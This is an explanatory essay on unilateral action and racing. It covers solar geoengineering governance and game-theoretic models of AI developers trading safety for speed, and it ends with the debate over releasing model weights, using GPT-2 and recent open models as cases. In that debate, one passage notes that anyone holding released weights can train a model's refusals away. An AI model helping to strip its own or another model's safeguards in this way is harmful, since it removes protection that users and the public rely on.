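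One test is to ask whether the actor would be content for a rival to launch the same initiative and take the credit, as somebody who cares only about the common good should be. Another is to see whether the actor still wants to proceed when the prize disappears, such as when a patent office refuses a claim. Both tests are imperfect because an actor can answer insincerely, and a belief that began as wishful thinking may outlast the reward that encouraged it. When the cause remains unclear, the figures above support treating both failures at once.

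### Why cooling the planet could be cheap

Solar geoengineering combines private advantage with disputed evidence on a global scale. It would cool the planet by reflecting a little more sunlight into space, most plausibly by spreading fine particles in the stratosphere. Large volcanoes do this naturally. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, it threw 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next year or so, according to Scientific American's *It's Time to Engineer the Sky*. Releasing perhaps a quarter of that amount each year, for a few billion dollars, could slow global warming within months.

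The low cost reverses the usual problem with climate change, where each country is tempted to leave the expensive work of cutting emissions to others. A country can cheaply cool the planet to a temperature closer to the one it wants, and every other country gets that temperature too.

Some countries may not welcome stratospheric aerosol geoengineering. *A Risk-Based Framework for Assessing the Effectiveness of Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* explains that, in climate models, it cannot minimise changes in temperature and rainfall at the same time, and that its effects would probably differ from region to region. Some regions might fare worse than they would under unchecked warming. Countries would then still disagree however good the science became, because they would correctly expect different results.

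The science is also uncertain enough for honest people to reach opposite conclusions. Roberts (2026), in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, interviews Dakota Gruener, whose organisation Reflective has catalogued the gaps in knowledge, including a factor-of-two disagreement about the basic physics of the particles. Keith thinks modest cooling, balanced between the hemispheres, would do little harm compared with its benefits. He wants a trusted assessment of existing research more than new research, and such an assessment would be the natural remedy if error were the main problem.

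### The free driver

The economist Martin Weitzman concentrated on the conflict of interest. In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015), he contrasted the free rider, who benefits from other people's efforts without contributing, with the "free driver", who can cheaply impose a choice on everybody. He cited an estimate that offsetting the warming projected for this century would cost around $8 billion a year. He thought any determined country with at least a medium-sized economy could afford that if nobody opposed it.

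In his model, each country has a preferred amount of cooling. Nothing stops a country from adding more, and he assumes others cannot easily undo it. The total therefore settles at the largest amount any country wants, which is more than the others would have preferred.

The best-shot rule applies again in Weitzman's free-driver problem, but here countries differ in their preferences rather than their errors. The free driver may understand the consequences perfectly. The unilateralist's curse can produce a similar excess among countries that all want the same thing. Better evidence could correct that excess, but it would not reduce the one Weitzman describes.

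Weitzman assumes that too much cooling is worse than too little. A country loses λ for each unit of cooling above its preferred level and 1 − λ for each unit below it, with λ greater than 1/2. He suggests setting λ at 3/4, which makes each unit of excess three times as bad as each unit of shortfall, and admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

Suppose a share s of the world's population wants one more unit of cooling. Those people gain s(1 − λ) in total, and the rest lose (1 − s)λ. The gain exceeds the loss only if s is greater than λ. If λ is 3/4, cooling should increase only when at least three quarters of the voters want more, and it should decrease whenever at least a quarter want less. Weitzman proved that this voting rule always leads to the level of cooling with the lowest total loss.

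Take five countries of equal population that prefer 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10 units of cooling. The figures below follow from Weitzman's formula.

| Amount of cooling | Total loss | Want more | Want less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 80% | 0% |
| 2 | 5.0 | 60% | 20% |
| 4 | 6.5 | 40% | 40% |
| 6 | 10.0 | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 21.0 | 0% | 80% |

The vote settles at 2 units, where too few people want a change in either direction. Without the vote, the country that prefers 10 units decides for everyone, and the total loss is about four times as large as with no cooling. That comparison depends on the preferences chosen, and Weitzman notes that the free driver's choice can also be better for the world than doing nothing.

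His proposal has the practical advantage of avoiding arguments over who should pay, which cause treaties on emissions to fail. Cooling is so cheap that countries would only have to agree on how much they want. He imagined a global assembly with votes in proportion to population, an executive to punish disobedience and a court to settle disputes.

He called the idea almost surely naive, because binding international votes have very few precedents. The proof also assumes that every country has the same λ, which he described as a very strong assumption. A low-lying state that expects to be submerged, for example, may consider too little cooling the worse error. And the country that prefers 10 units can still afford to supply them after losing the vote, so the rule works only if the executive has real power over that country.

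### When opponents can push back

In *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty* (2020), Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues tested the free-driver prediction with 144 students at the University of Bologna. They put the students in teams of two because teams tend to decide more rationally than individuals and because a pair crudely resembles a government reaching a collective decision. In the instructions, they called the activity "production" and never mentioned the climate.

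The teams first played in pairs for ten rounds, then in groups of six for fifteen. In each group of six, the ideal total production was 2 units for two teams, 6 for two and 10 for two. Every team started each round with 150 points and lost 4 points for each unit it produced, plus 10 for each unit by which the group's total differed from the team's ideal. All of this was public knowledge.

A team with an ideal of 10 should keep producing until the total reaches 10, since it gives up 4 points for each unit and avoids losing 10. The group as a whole would earn the most with a total of 6. In the experiment the total averaged 9.8, and the teams that wanted 10 produced 86 per cent of it. The group earned 82 per cent of the highest possible sum, slightly less than the predicted 87 per cent.

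In half of the sessions, teams could also produce negative units, at the same price, to cancel what others had done. The climate equivalent would be releasing particles that absorb heat. In theory, the teams at the two extremes should produce as much as they can in opposite directions, while the middle teams bring the total to 6. That total would give the planet the best temperature, but the wasted production would reduce earnings to 67 per cent of the maximum.

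The actual result was about half that. In the table, the first earnings column is calculated from the payoffs, and the other two show what the teams earned per round.

| Team's ideal total | If nobody produces | Production only | Production and counter-production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 130 | 70 | 33 |
| 6 | 90 | 109 | 67 |
| 10 | 50 | 115 | 23 |
| **Group's share of the best result** | **75%** | **82%** | **34%** |

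The average total with counter-production was 5.97, almost exactly the best level of 6, but the totals varied widely. The total was exactly 6 in only 4.4 per cent of rounds, zero or less in about 23 per cent, and 15 or more in about 16 per cent. Missing the best level cost the groups 44 per cent of the possible earnings, twice as much as the wasted effort did.

Abatayo and colleagues suggest that many teams avoided extreme choices to prevent escalation. This made them harder to predict, so other teams kept reacting to the wrong total. The swings shrank with experience but never disappeared. They caused much smaller losses when only two teams played.

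The ability to retaliate therefore hurt the teams it might have protected. Teams that wanted a total of 2 earned less than half as much when they could retaliate as when they had to accept whatever the others produced. A country that dislikes another country's cooling programme could still find it worthwhile to retaliate once the programme began, even though everyone would be better off if neither side could.

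The free drivers did less harm in this experiment than in the numerical example of Weitzman's model. Unlimited production still left the group better off than no production, partly because the losses from too much and too little were equal. The game left out side effects and uncertainty about how much cooling each unit would bring, so it tested conflicting interests, not mistaken estimates. Teams could not talk to one another, although talking greatly improved results in the token experiments. Abatayo and colleagues expect that talking might help here too, and that the threat of military action might limit free driving. They also think unequal wealth among teams might make free driving worse, since the regions that will suffer most from warming are also the poorest.

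### Whether a state would act alone

Low cost makes it possible to act alone, but for several reasons this is less likely than the model implies. More recent research supports Armstrong's view that governments would insist on negotiating. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the Earth's temperature.

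One obstacle is the lack of suitable aircraft. Wake Smith, who studies how such a programme would work, said in Harvard Magazine's *Emergency Response to Climate Tipping Points* (2024) that no existing aircraft could deliver enough particles to shade the whole globe. The stratosphere is lower near the poles, so a polar programme could use modified existing planes. A state that wanted to cool the entire planet would first have to design and build a new fleet, which would give others time to notice and object.

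The cooling also needs constant renewal because, according to Roberts, sulphur particles typically stay in the stratosphere for 12 to 18 months. A laboratory can publish a dangerous method in a day and need do nothing more, whereas a state would have to keep flying for years while its opponents applied sanctions or threatened its airfields. A first launch would not guarantee the later ones, so the chance that at least one of twenty nations goes ahead is much higher than the chance of sustained cooling.

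That protection weakens with time. Greenhouse gases would continue to build up during the flights, and if the flights stopped suddenly, the warming they had masked would arrive quickly. Researchers call this termination shock. If a state kept a programme going for several decades, even its critics might be afraid to end it.

States that refrain from geoengineering in a peaceful world might not do so in a worse one. *Climate mitigation policies and the potential pathways to conflict* points out that most other ways of limiting climate change are more likely where countries already cooperate, while geoengineering may not depend on cooperation. A government whose country's harvests were failing might also go ahead despite sanctions that would deter it today. Several states could also act together without asking the rest. They would share the burden of resisting pressure, and the states that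 objected would be in the same position as if one state had acted alone.

### Private ventures and missing rules

The clearest cases of separate action so far involve companies working on a tiny scale. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, releases sulphur dioxide from weather balloons and sells "Cooling Credits" to the public. Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026) attributes incidents such as a start-up's unauthorised release in Mexico in 2022 to the lack of unified international rules. Balloons this small cannot noticeably cool the planet, but they show that a company can begin without general consent.

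Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli company founded in 2023 by three Israeli physicists, has larger ambitions. It is developing its own reflective particles and systems to disperse and monitor them. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that the company wants to sell to governments. Its backers include the venture fund Lowercarbon Capital, which led a $60 million round, and the Agnelli family's investment company, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026).

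The company says it does not intend to cool the planet itself. In Infostart's *Klímavédelem* (2026), co-founder Yanai Yedvab describes its role as supplying tools and scientific data to governments, which would make the decision. He may be sincere, but his investors will earn much more if governments decide in favour of cooling, and the company would supply some of the evidence for that decision.

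Secrecy makes that evidence hard to check. By April 2026, Stardust had published its guiding principles but had not revealed what its particles were made of. Yedvab promised the details within months. Cynthia Scharf of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels complained that nobody knew what the company wanted to put into the stratosphere for profit. A firm has a commercial reason to keep an invention secret, but doing so prevents other scientists from correcting its mistakes.

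Reports conflict about Stardust's plans. In March 2026, IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* stated that outdoor experiments could start as early as April. Yedvab said the company would run no field tests until specific regulations existed, and would work only in laboratories and on computers until then. This conditional commitment is unusual because it depends on governments writing rules, not on competitors holding back. A rival that made no such promise could test first.

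Existing international rules leave room for that. According to IO+, a de facto moratorium linked to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity covers large-scale projects but does not explicitly prohibit small-scale commercial research. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025), in *Geoengineering*, warn that geoengineering could increase tension between countries because no international framework governs it. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, adds that states and companies increasingly seem to pursue the technology for a strategic edge. In the combined model, such an edge raises b for everyone who might obtain it, and better climate science would not lower b.

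Specialists disagree about what the rules should be. Hundreds of researchers have signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which calls for an end to public funding of research in the field. In October 2026, the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy organised a meeting in Reykjavik where more than 250 people from six continents discussed deliberate intervention in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes the participants as deeply divided over money, governance and deployment.

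Some opinions have moved towards caution as solar geoengineering has become more practical. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, is by someone who supported research for years but now opposes the technology. Ending public research would slow a state that relied on it. Companies with something to sell would also hold more of the evidence, unless governments restricted private research too.

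A negotiation exercise at Queen Mary University of London suggests how hard it might be to reach an agreement about cooling the Earth. Scientists, military personnel and former officials played the American and Chinese governments, technology companies, campaign groups and indigenous peoples, according to *Вчені змоделювали, що буде, якщо людство спробує охолодити Землю*, a report by the Ukrainian news site GSMinfo. They negotiated over three stages, set in the present, 2027 and 2028, and never reached a deal. News of climate disasters hardly changed their positions, and they often did not respond to expert evidence on the effects of cooling.

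In the role-play, the American and Chinese delegations rejected any rule that might limit their own research or favour their rival. Reports of suspicious research flights then led to accusations, and the delegations left convinced that their competitors had secret programmes. Some of these suspicions were false, and inspectors with access to the flights might have corrected them, but the two delegations had refused limits before the reports arrived. A single role-play cannot predict what governments would do, but this one suggests that verification would have to come with some reason to accept limits.

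## Models of an AI race

Rival developers of artificial intelligence (AI), whether companies or states, are in much the same position as those delegations. Each wants to be ahead and may suspect the others of moving faster than they admit. A developer that shortens its safety tests can finish sooner. As on the shared pasture, it keeps the gain, but people everywhere share the harm if its system then causes a disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a commercial example, in which a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor.

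Being first matters more in an AI race than on a shared pasture. The second developer to build a very powerful system may gain little, whereas the second herder to add a cow gains about as much as the first. A developer whose system causes a disaster may also lose the prize and everything else, while a herder who overgrazes still comes out ahead. Even a selfish developer therefore has some reason for caution, and the models below differ mainly in how strong that reason is.

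### Speed against safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out a model that several researchers later extended. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to µ. Each also chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely.

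A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, where e measures enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then work out the Nash equilibrium for three settings that differ in what the teams know. In the no-information setting, a team does not know even its own capability. The researchers thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

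If every team chooses the same s, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth es more to it than a rival's win. But its AI also becomes more dangerous by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when es/µ = 1/n, so each team chooses

s = µ/(en)

or complete safety if that formula gives more than 1.

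In the private-information setting, each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again capped at 1. Weak teams take fewer precautions than strong ones because they would otherwise have little chance of winning.

When all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap, Δ, between the capabilities of the best team and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from competing is at most s − Δ. Its expected payoff from letting the leader win is (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to compete as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1. The leader still wins, but it has to take some risk when the runner-up is close enough that Δ is less than e.

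### A race between two teams

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, with e = 1 and µ = 2. With no information, both choose s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, and there is no risk of disaster. With private information, the stronger team chooses 1.5/2 = 0.75, so the risk is 25 per cent. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team cuts its safety to the gap between them, 0.3, and the risk rises to 70 per cent.

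Publicity has the opposite effect when the teams are far apart. If their capabilities are 1.8 and 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9 when it knows only its own capability. When it also knows its rival's capability, it can choose complete safety and still win.

The table averages over all possible capabilities, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| Teams | Enmity, e | Range of capability, µ | Risk with no information | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
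|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 0% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning safely and the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. Armstrong and colleagues still think encouraging teams to merge is usually more useful than dividing them, because division would help only if the teams forgot one another's capabilities.

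Publicity raises the risk in four of the five rows because a public race is dangerous whenever the best two teams are close, while a private race is dangerous only if every team is weak. At lower enmity and low µ, publicity can reduce the risk by letting the leader see when it is safely ahead.

The best team wins in all three settings, so the risks do not change which team gets the prize. In the race with e = 1 and µ = 2, a rule that enforced complete safety would give each team an average payoff of 0.5, because each would win half the time. With public capabilities and no such rule, each team's average payoff is 0.29. Of the losses here, this one most resembles the herders' predicament.

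### When a small lead may not be enough

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, however narrow the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a race between two states. If one state's score is ahead by k, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−mk))

where m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.3 wins 57 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 95 per cent of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the race becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues described.

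Cutting corners does less to improve a team's chance of winning when luck matters more, so a less decisive race is usually safer. Decisiveness also changes the effect of disclosing capabilities. In simulations with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public capabilities were safer than private ones until m reached about 6, and riskier above that. Even in a very decisive race, disclosure may add little risk. For the same µ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49.5 per cent whether capabilities are public or private.

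Emery-Xu and colleagues use the atomic bomb to illustrate decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the American and British governments could see that extra effort would bring a bomb closer. The United States later went ahead with the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable.

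Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War missile race to illustrate how secrecy can make a race worse. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officials believed they were far behind and built their own missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Proof of the true Soviet number might have slowed the Americans down. In the satellite race, public information sped up the competition. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 revealed how close the two rivals were, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. Both cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and other differences between the cases could explain the outcomes.

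They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. A losing state may run dangerous tests before the race ends. If both states' precautions count equally, each state receives only part of the benefit of its own precautions, as a herder does. In the two-team example with no information, e = 1 and µ = 2, their formula halves each state's safety level, and the risk rises from zero to 50 per cent.

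### A prisoner's dilemma or a game of trust

Many people who favour racing believe a developer should go fast whatever its rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents that view as a prisoner's dilemma and then disputes it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) A small game with invented numbers shows what the dispute depends on.

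Two equally capable developers each choose to be careful or fast. A careful developer's AI is safe, while a fast developer's AI causes a disaster with probability p. A fast developer beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. A developer gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and no disaster occurs, and 0 otherwise.

| Choices | One developer's payoff if p is 30% | The same developer's payoff if p is 60% |
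|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It alone is fast | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Both are fast | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Its rival alone is fast | 0 | 0 |

At 30 per cent, a developer does better by going fast whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 60 per cent, a developer does better by doing the same as its rival, so there are two equilibria, one where both are careful and one where both race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls the second game a trust dilemma and argues that it is the better model of a race to superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field.

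A safe equilibrium still requires each developer to have some confidence that its rival will be careful. At p = 60 per cent, a developer should be careful only if it thinks the chance of its rival being careful is more than two-thirds. At p = 90 per cent, that threshold falls to one in nine.

Mutual care becomes stable only above p = 50 per cent because a disaster in this game is no worse than losing. If a disaster is instead worth −C to a developer, with winning worth 1 and losing 0, mutual care is stable whenever p(1 + C) is more than one half. With C = 9, it is stable when p is above 5 per cent. People who agree on the probability of disaster can therefore disagree about whether mutual care is stable, because one of them thinks the disaster would be much worse.

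*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) models two states that must each either pause work on superintelligence or race towards it. The model's parameters are the gap in capability between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of the AI and the uncertainty about what it would take to build it. If the harm from losing control is high enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If the harm is low, both race, especially when they are close in capability. At intermediate levels of harm, they may face a game of trust, or the leader may pause while the state behind races in the hope of overtaking it.

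A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage or when neither side can be sure that a sprint would succeed. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. At that risk, mutual care is stable in the small game above only if C is more than about 2.3. But the surveys record opinions, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. Two of its seven authors also work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. This affiliation is a reason to examine the chosen values closely, though it does not make the mathematics wrong.

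A laggard that would otherwise race may accept a trade. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can be self-enforcing, but it also narrows the gap between the two, which can make a race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

### Evidence about danger and evidence about who is ahead

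Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information concerns a different kind of information from the kind actors share to remedy the unilateralist's curse. The five laboratories would have shared evidence about how harmful publication was. In the race model, every team already knows how dangerous each safety level is, and learns from disclosure only how close its rivals are.

Suppose the true value of p in the small game is 60 per cent, but one developer estimates it at 30 per cent. That developer goes fast, and if its rival expects this, the rival goes fast too. If they pool their evidence and both arrive at 60 per cent, they can aim for a safe equilibrium. Telling them that they are equally advanced would not correct the mistaken estimate, and in a race like Armstrong's it would give both a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

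However, accurate evidence about danger does not always slow a race. If both developers believe that p is 60 per cent and then learn that it is 30, each has reason to go fast, and their average payoff falls from 0.50 to 0.35. This could not happen to the five laboratories, because none of them wanted to beat the others.

The two kinds of evidence are also hard to separate in practice. A test that shows what a new AI system could do in the wrong hands also shows how advanced its developer is, so keeping the results secret hides both. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate about the risks. It adds that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, as in the unilateralist's curse. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed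 safety concerns.

### Watching whether a rival slows down

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, but real developers can also use information about their rivals to change course later.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Every advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. At first, the extra profit from advancing outweighs the risk, and each firm keeps going whatever its rival does. Later, each would rather stop, provided the other stops too.

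If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in any equilibrium neither goes past the point where a firm would stop if its rival were not advancing. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If firms find out too slowly, racing until a disaster happens can also be an equilibrium.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can make matters worse when firms distrust each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm sees only about an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational, and expects an irrational rival never to stop. If news of a stop takes three units of time to arrive on average, both firms may stop together. If it takes one unit, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm prefers to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If it takes half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and endless racing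 is no longer an equilibrium.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster is zero as long as neither firm's technology gets ahead of it. Firms that pace themselves stay level with safety research. Fudenberg and Koh list Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) among earlier researchers who analysed AI competition without a formal model.

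The following figures are invented but follow from their formulas. Developing at full speed raises a firm's profits by 10 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 5 per cent. Safety research advances half as fast as full-speed development, and firms discount future profits by 10 per cent a year. When technology is ahead of safety research, there is a constant annual risk of disaster.

If both firms race, each gains 5 per cent a year from development, net of the damage its rival does. If both pace themselves at half speed, each gains 2.5 per cent, so racing adds only 2.5 per cent. When the disaster risk is below 2.5 per cent a year, a firm therefore prefers to race even if its rival joins in, and lasting restraint fails. A firm that slows to half speed while its rival keeps racing gives up 5 per cent a year, so endless racing by both remains an equilibrium until the risk exceeds 5 per cent.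 Between 2.5 and 5 per cent, racing and pacing are both possible, as in the game of trust. If safety research advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, the two boundaries would fall to 1 and 2 per cent, because firms would give up less by pacing.

Firms can also hide what they have built until they release it, so a firm that secretly races can build up a lead before its rival responds. In this example, the firms can sustain pacing if that delay is at most about 2.9 years when the annual risk is 3 per cent, or about 11 years when it is 4 per cent. Outside evaluators who reported on unreleased systems would shorten the delay. Disclosure helps here because each firm can respond to a broken promise, which the teams in Armstrong's model could not do.

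In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, each firm knows how the risk grows, and in the later model both firms can also see where safety research ends and danger begins. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, by contrast, cooperation collapsed when players were unsure of a threshold, even though they knew the odds. The firms in the models, however, care only about their own profits. They would find it easier to hold back if they also counted the harm to everyone else.

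### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested some of these ideas on pairs of people, who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but built up a risk for the player who made them. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the experiment.

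Participants played unsafely partly because of their own early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind, not only because of a taste for risk. This supports the idea that a competitor who is behind is dangerous. But the risk fell only on the player who took it, so the experiment left out the harm to others that makes a race resemble a commons. An earlier model, *To regulate or not* (2019), makes the same simplification.

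Competition may sometimes raise spending on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models firms that build on a common provider's AI and compete partly through their safety investments. These firms generally invest more than they would if they coordinated to maximise joint profits, although competition also cuts the profits that pay for it. A market can reward safety in this way only where customers notice it, and many of the harms described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* fall on people who are not customers.

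### How much speed safety costs

None of these models predicts the chance of an AI disaster, because nobody has measured the quantities that determine it. Enmity between developers has no natural unit, and surveys are a weak basis for estimating the danger. *Against racing to AGI* advises readers to consider only the ranking of the payoffs in its tables. That is sensible for a two-by-two game, but the ranking depends on the disputed quantities.

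The most important unknown may be how much a developer gains by skipping precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so a higher µ means that this gain is smaller relative to differences in capability. For two teams with maximum enmity and public capabilities, the risk of disaster is 83 per cent when µ is 0.5, 42 per cent when µ is 2, and about 10 per cent when µ is 10.

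Some precautions probably slow a developer more than others. A check that finds faults early may save time, while a six-month wait for outside testers does not. The models combine all precautions into one number, so even a reliable estimate of how much one precaution slows development would not show how much speed a developer could gain by abandoning the rest.

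## Release, pause and restraint among AI developers and governments

AI developers have to decide whether to publish their models and how fast to build the next ones. Publishing a model means releasing its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can copy, run and alter it. One willing developer is enough to make such a model public, and nobody can recall the copies, so the decision resembles the five laboratories' choice about the virus. Slowing down is more like a herder's decision to hold back a cow. Neither comparison is exact, because companies also publish models for profit, and some that race ahead sincerely believe they can do so safely.

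### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. The model could continue any text a user gave it, and the company feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. It therefore withheld the full model of 1.5 billion weights and released one with 124 million. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI called this a staged release and used the time between releases to look for misuse.

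The plan worked only as long as nobody else published first. In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had built his own copy and intended to release it. After talking to OpenAI staff and others, he decided not to. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he explained that he worried less about GPT-2 itself than about weakening a norm of caution that might be needed for later models.

But that August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a copy of the full-size model. Training the copy had taken about $50,000 worth of computing. They argued that others could do the same, and that such models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

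When OpenAI released its own full version of GPT-2 in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full version's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August. One willing publisher had ended the group's restraint, as in the model of the curse. But publication seems to have done little harm, so GPT-2 is not an example of the curse itself.

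The argument that others would publish anyway can mislead even when it is true. A developer who expects a rival to publish in six months will count only six months of harm against its own release, however bad the release would be overall. If several developers reason this way, each one justifies its own release by the releases it expects from the others.

### Open weights in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic faced a similar choice with much more at stake. Its model Claude Mythos had found critical weaknesses in every major operating system and browser, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter (*AI #163*). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to cybersecurity companies first, so that they could fix software before attackers had anything comparable.

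The protection lasts until somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model. In September the Chinese company Xiaomi said its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3 on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series* (2026). Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 led the index that month with 58. In November Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that the gap was still very large and that no open model was yet in the same class as Claude Fable, Anthropic's top model.

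A restricted model's lead over open models may be short, though. Many of the strongest open models come from China, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six or seven months behind American ones. If open models stay that far behind, a restricted release gives defenders only months to prepare.

Naam (2026), a computer scientist and novelist, argues for open release in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*. He considers concentrated power the greatest risk. He says that broad access helps defenders secure their own systems and that competition makes a monopoly less likely, especially if some competing models are open. He adds that people could use one developer's AI to check another's.

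Project Glasswing gave some defenders the first of these benefits without giving attackers the same tool. But Anthropic chose who would get the tool, and Naam worries about that kind of power. He accepts that open models will do some damage, as every technology has, but thinks the proposed controls could lead to totalitarianism.

The main argument against open release is that developers cannot correct a mistake afterwards. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse dangerous requests, add filters or withdraw the model, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Naam says he would change his mind about open release if he believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. But if developers keep releasing weights until that danger is evident, the first model to show it may already be public.

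This is an honest disagreement about the value of an initiative, as in the laboratory example, but profit also affects who publishes. The leading companies sell access to their models and would lose revenue by giving the weights away, so both caution and profit give them reason to withhold the weights. A company further behind has more to gain from publishing, because free weights attract developers and limit what its rivals can charge. For now, this tends to keep the models with the most dangerous abilities closed, but that will change once the companies behind catch up to the same level. Each additional developer that reaches that level adds another chance of publication.

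### Whether one developer's slowdown helps

When one user of the pasture grazed less, the others grazed more and offset most of the reduction. AI companies fear a similar response from their rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. So even if all the companies favour a slowdown, each may refuse to go first.

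But rivals that learn from the leader may slow down when it does. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. They also use methods that American companies have already shown to work, and benefit from leaks and theft. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 or 14 months behind American developers instead of six or seven.

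If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the American lead might barely change. Limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. These are estimates, since nobody has tried either policy, but they weaken the claim that the United States must reach an agreement with China before slowing down.

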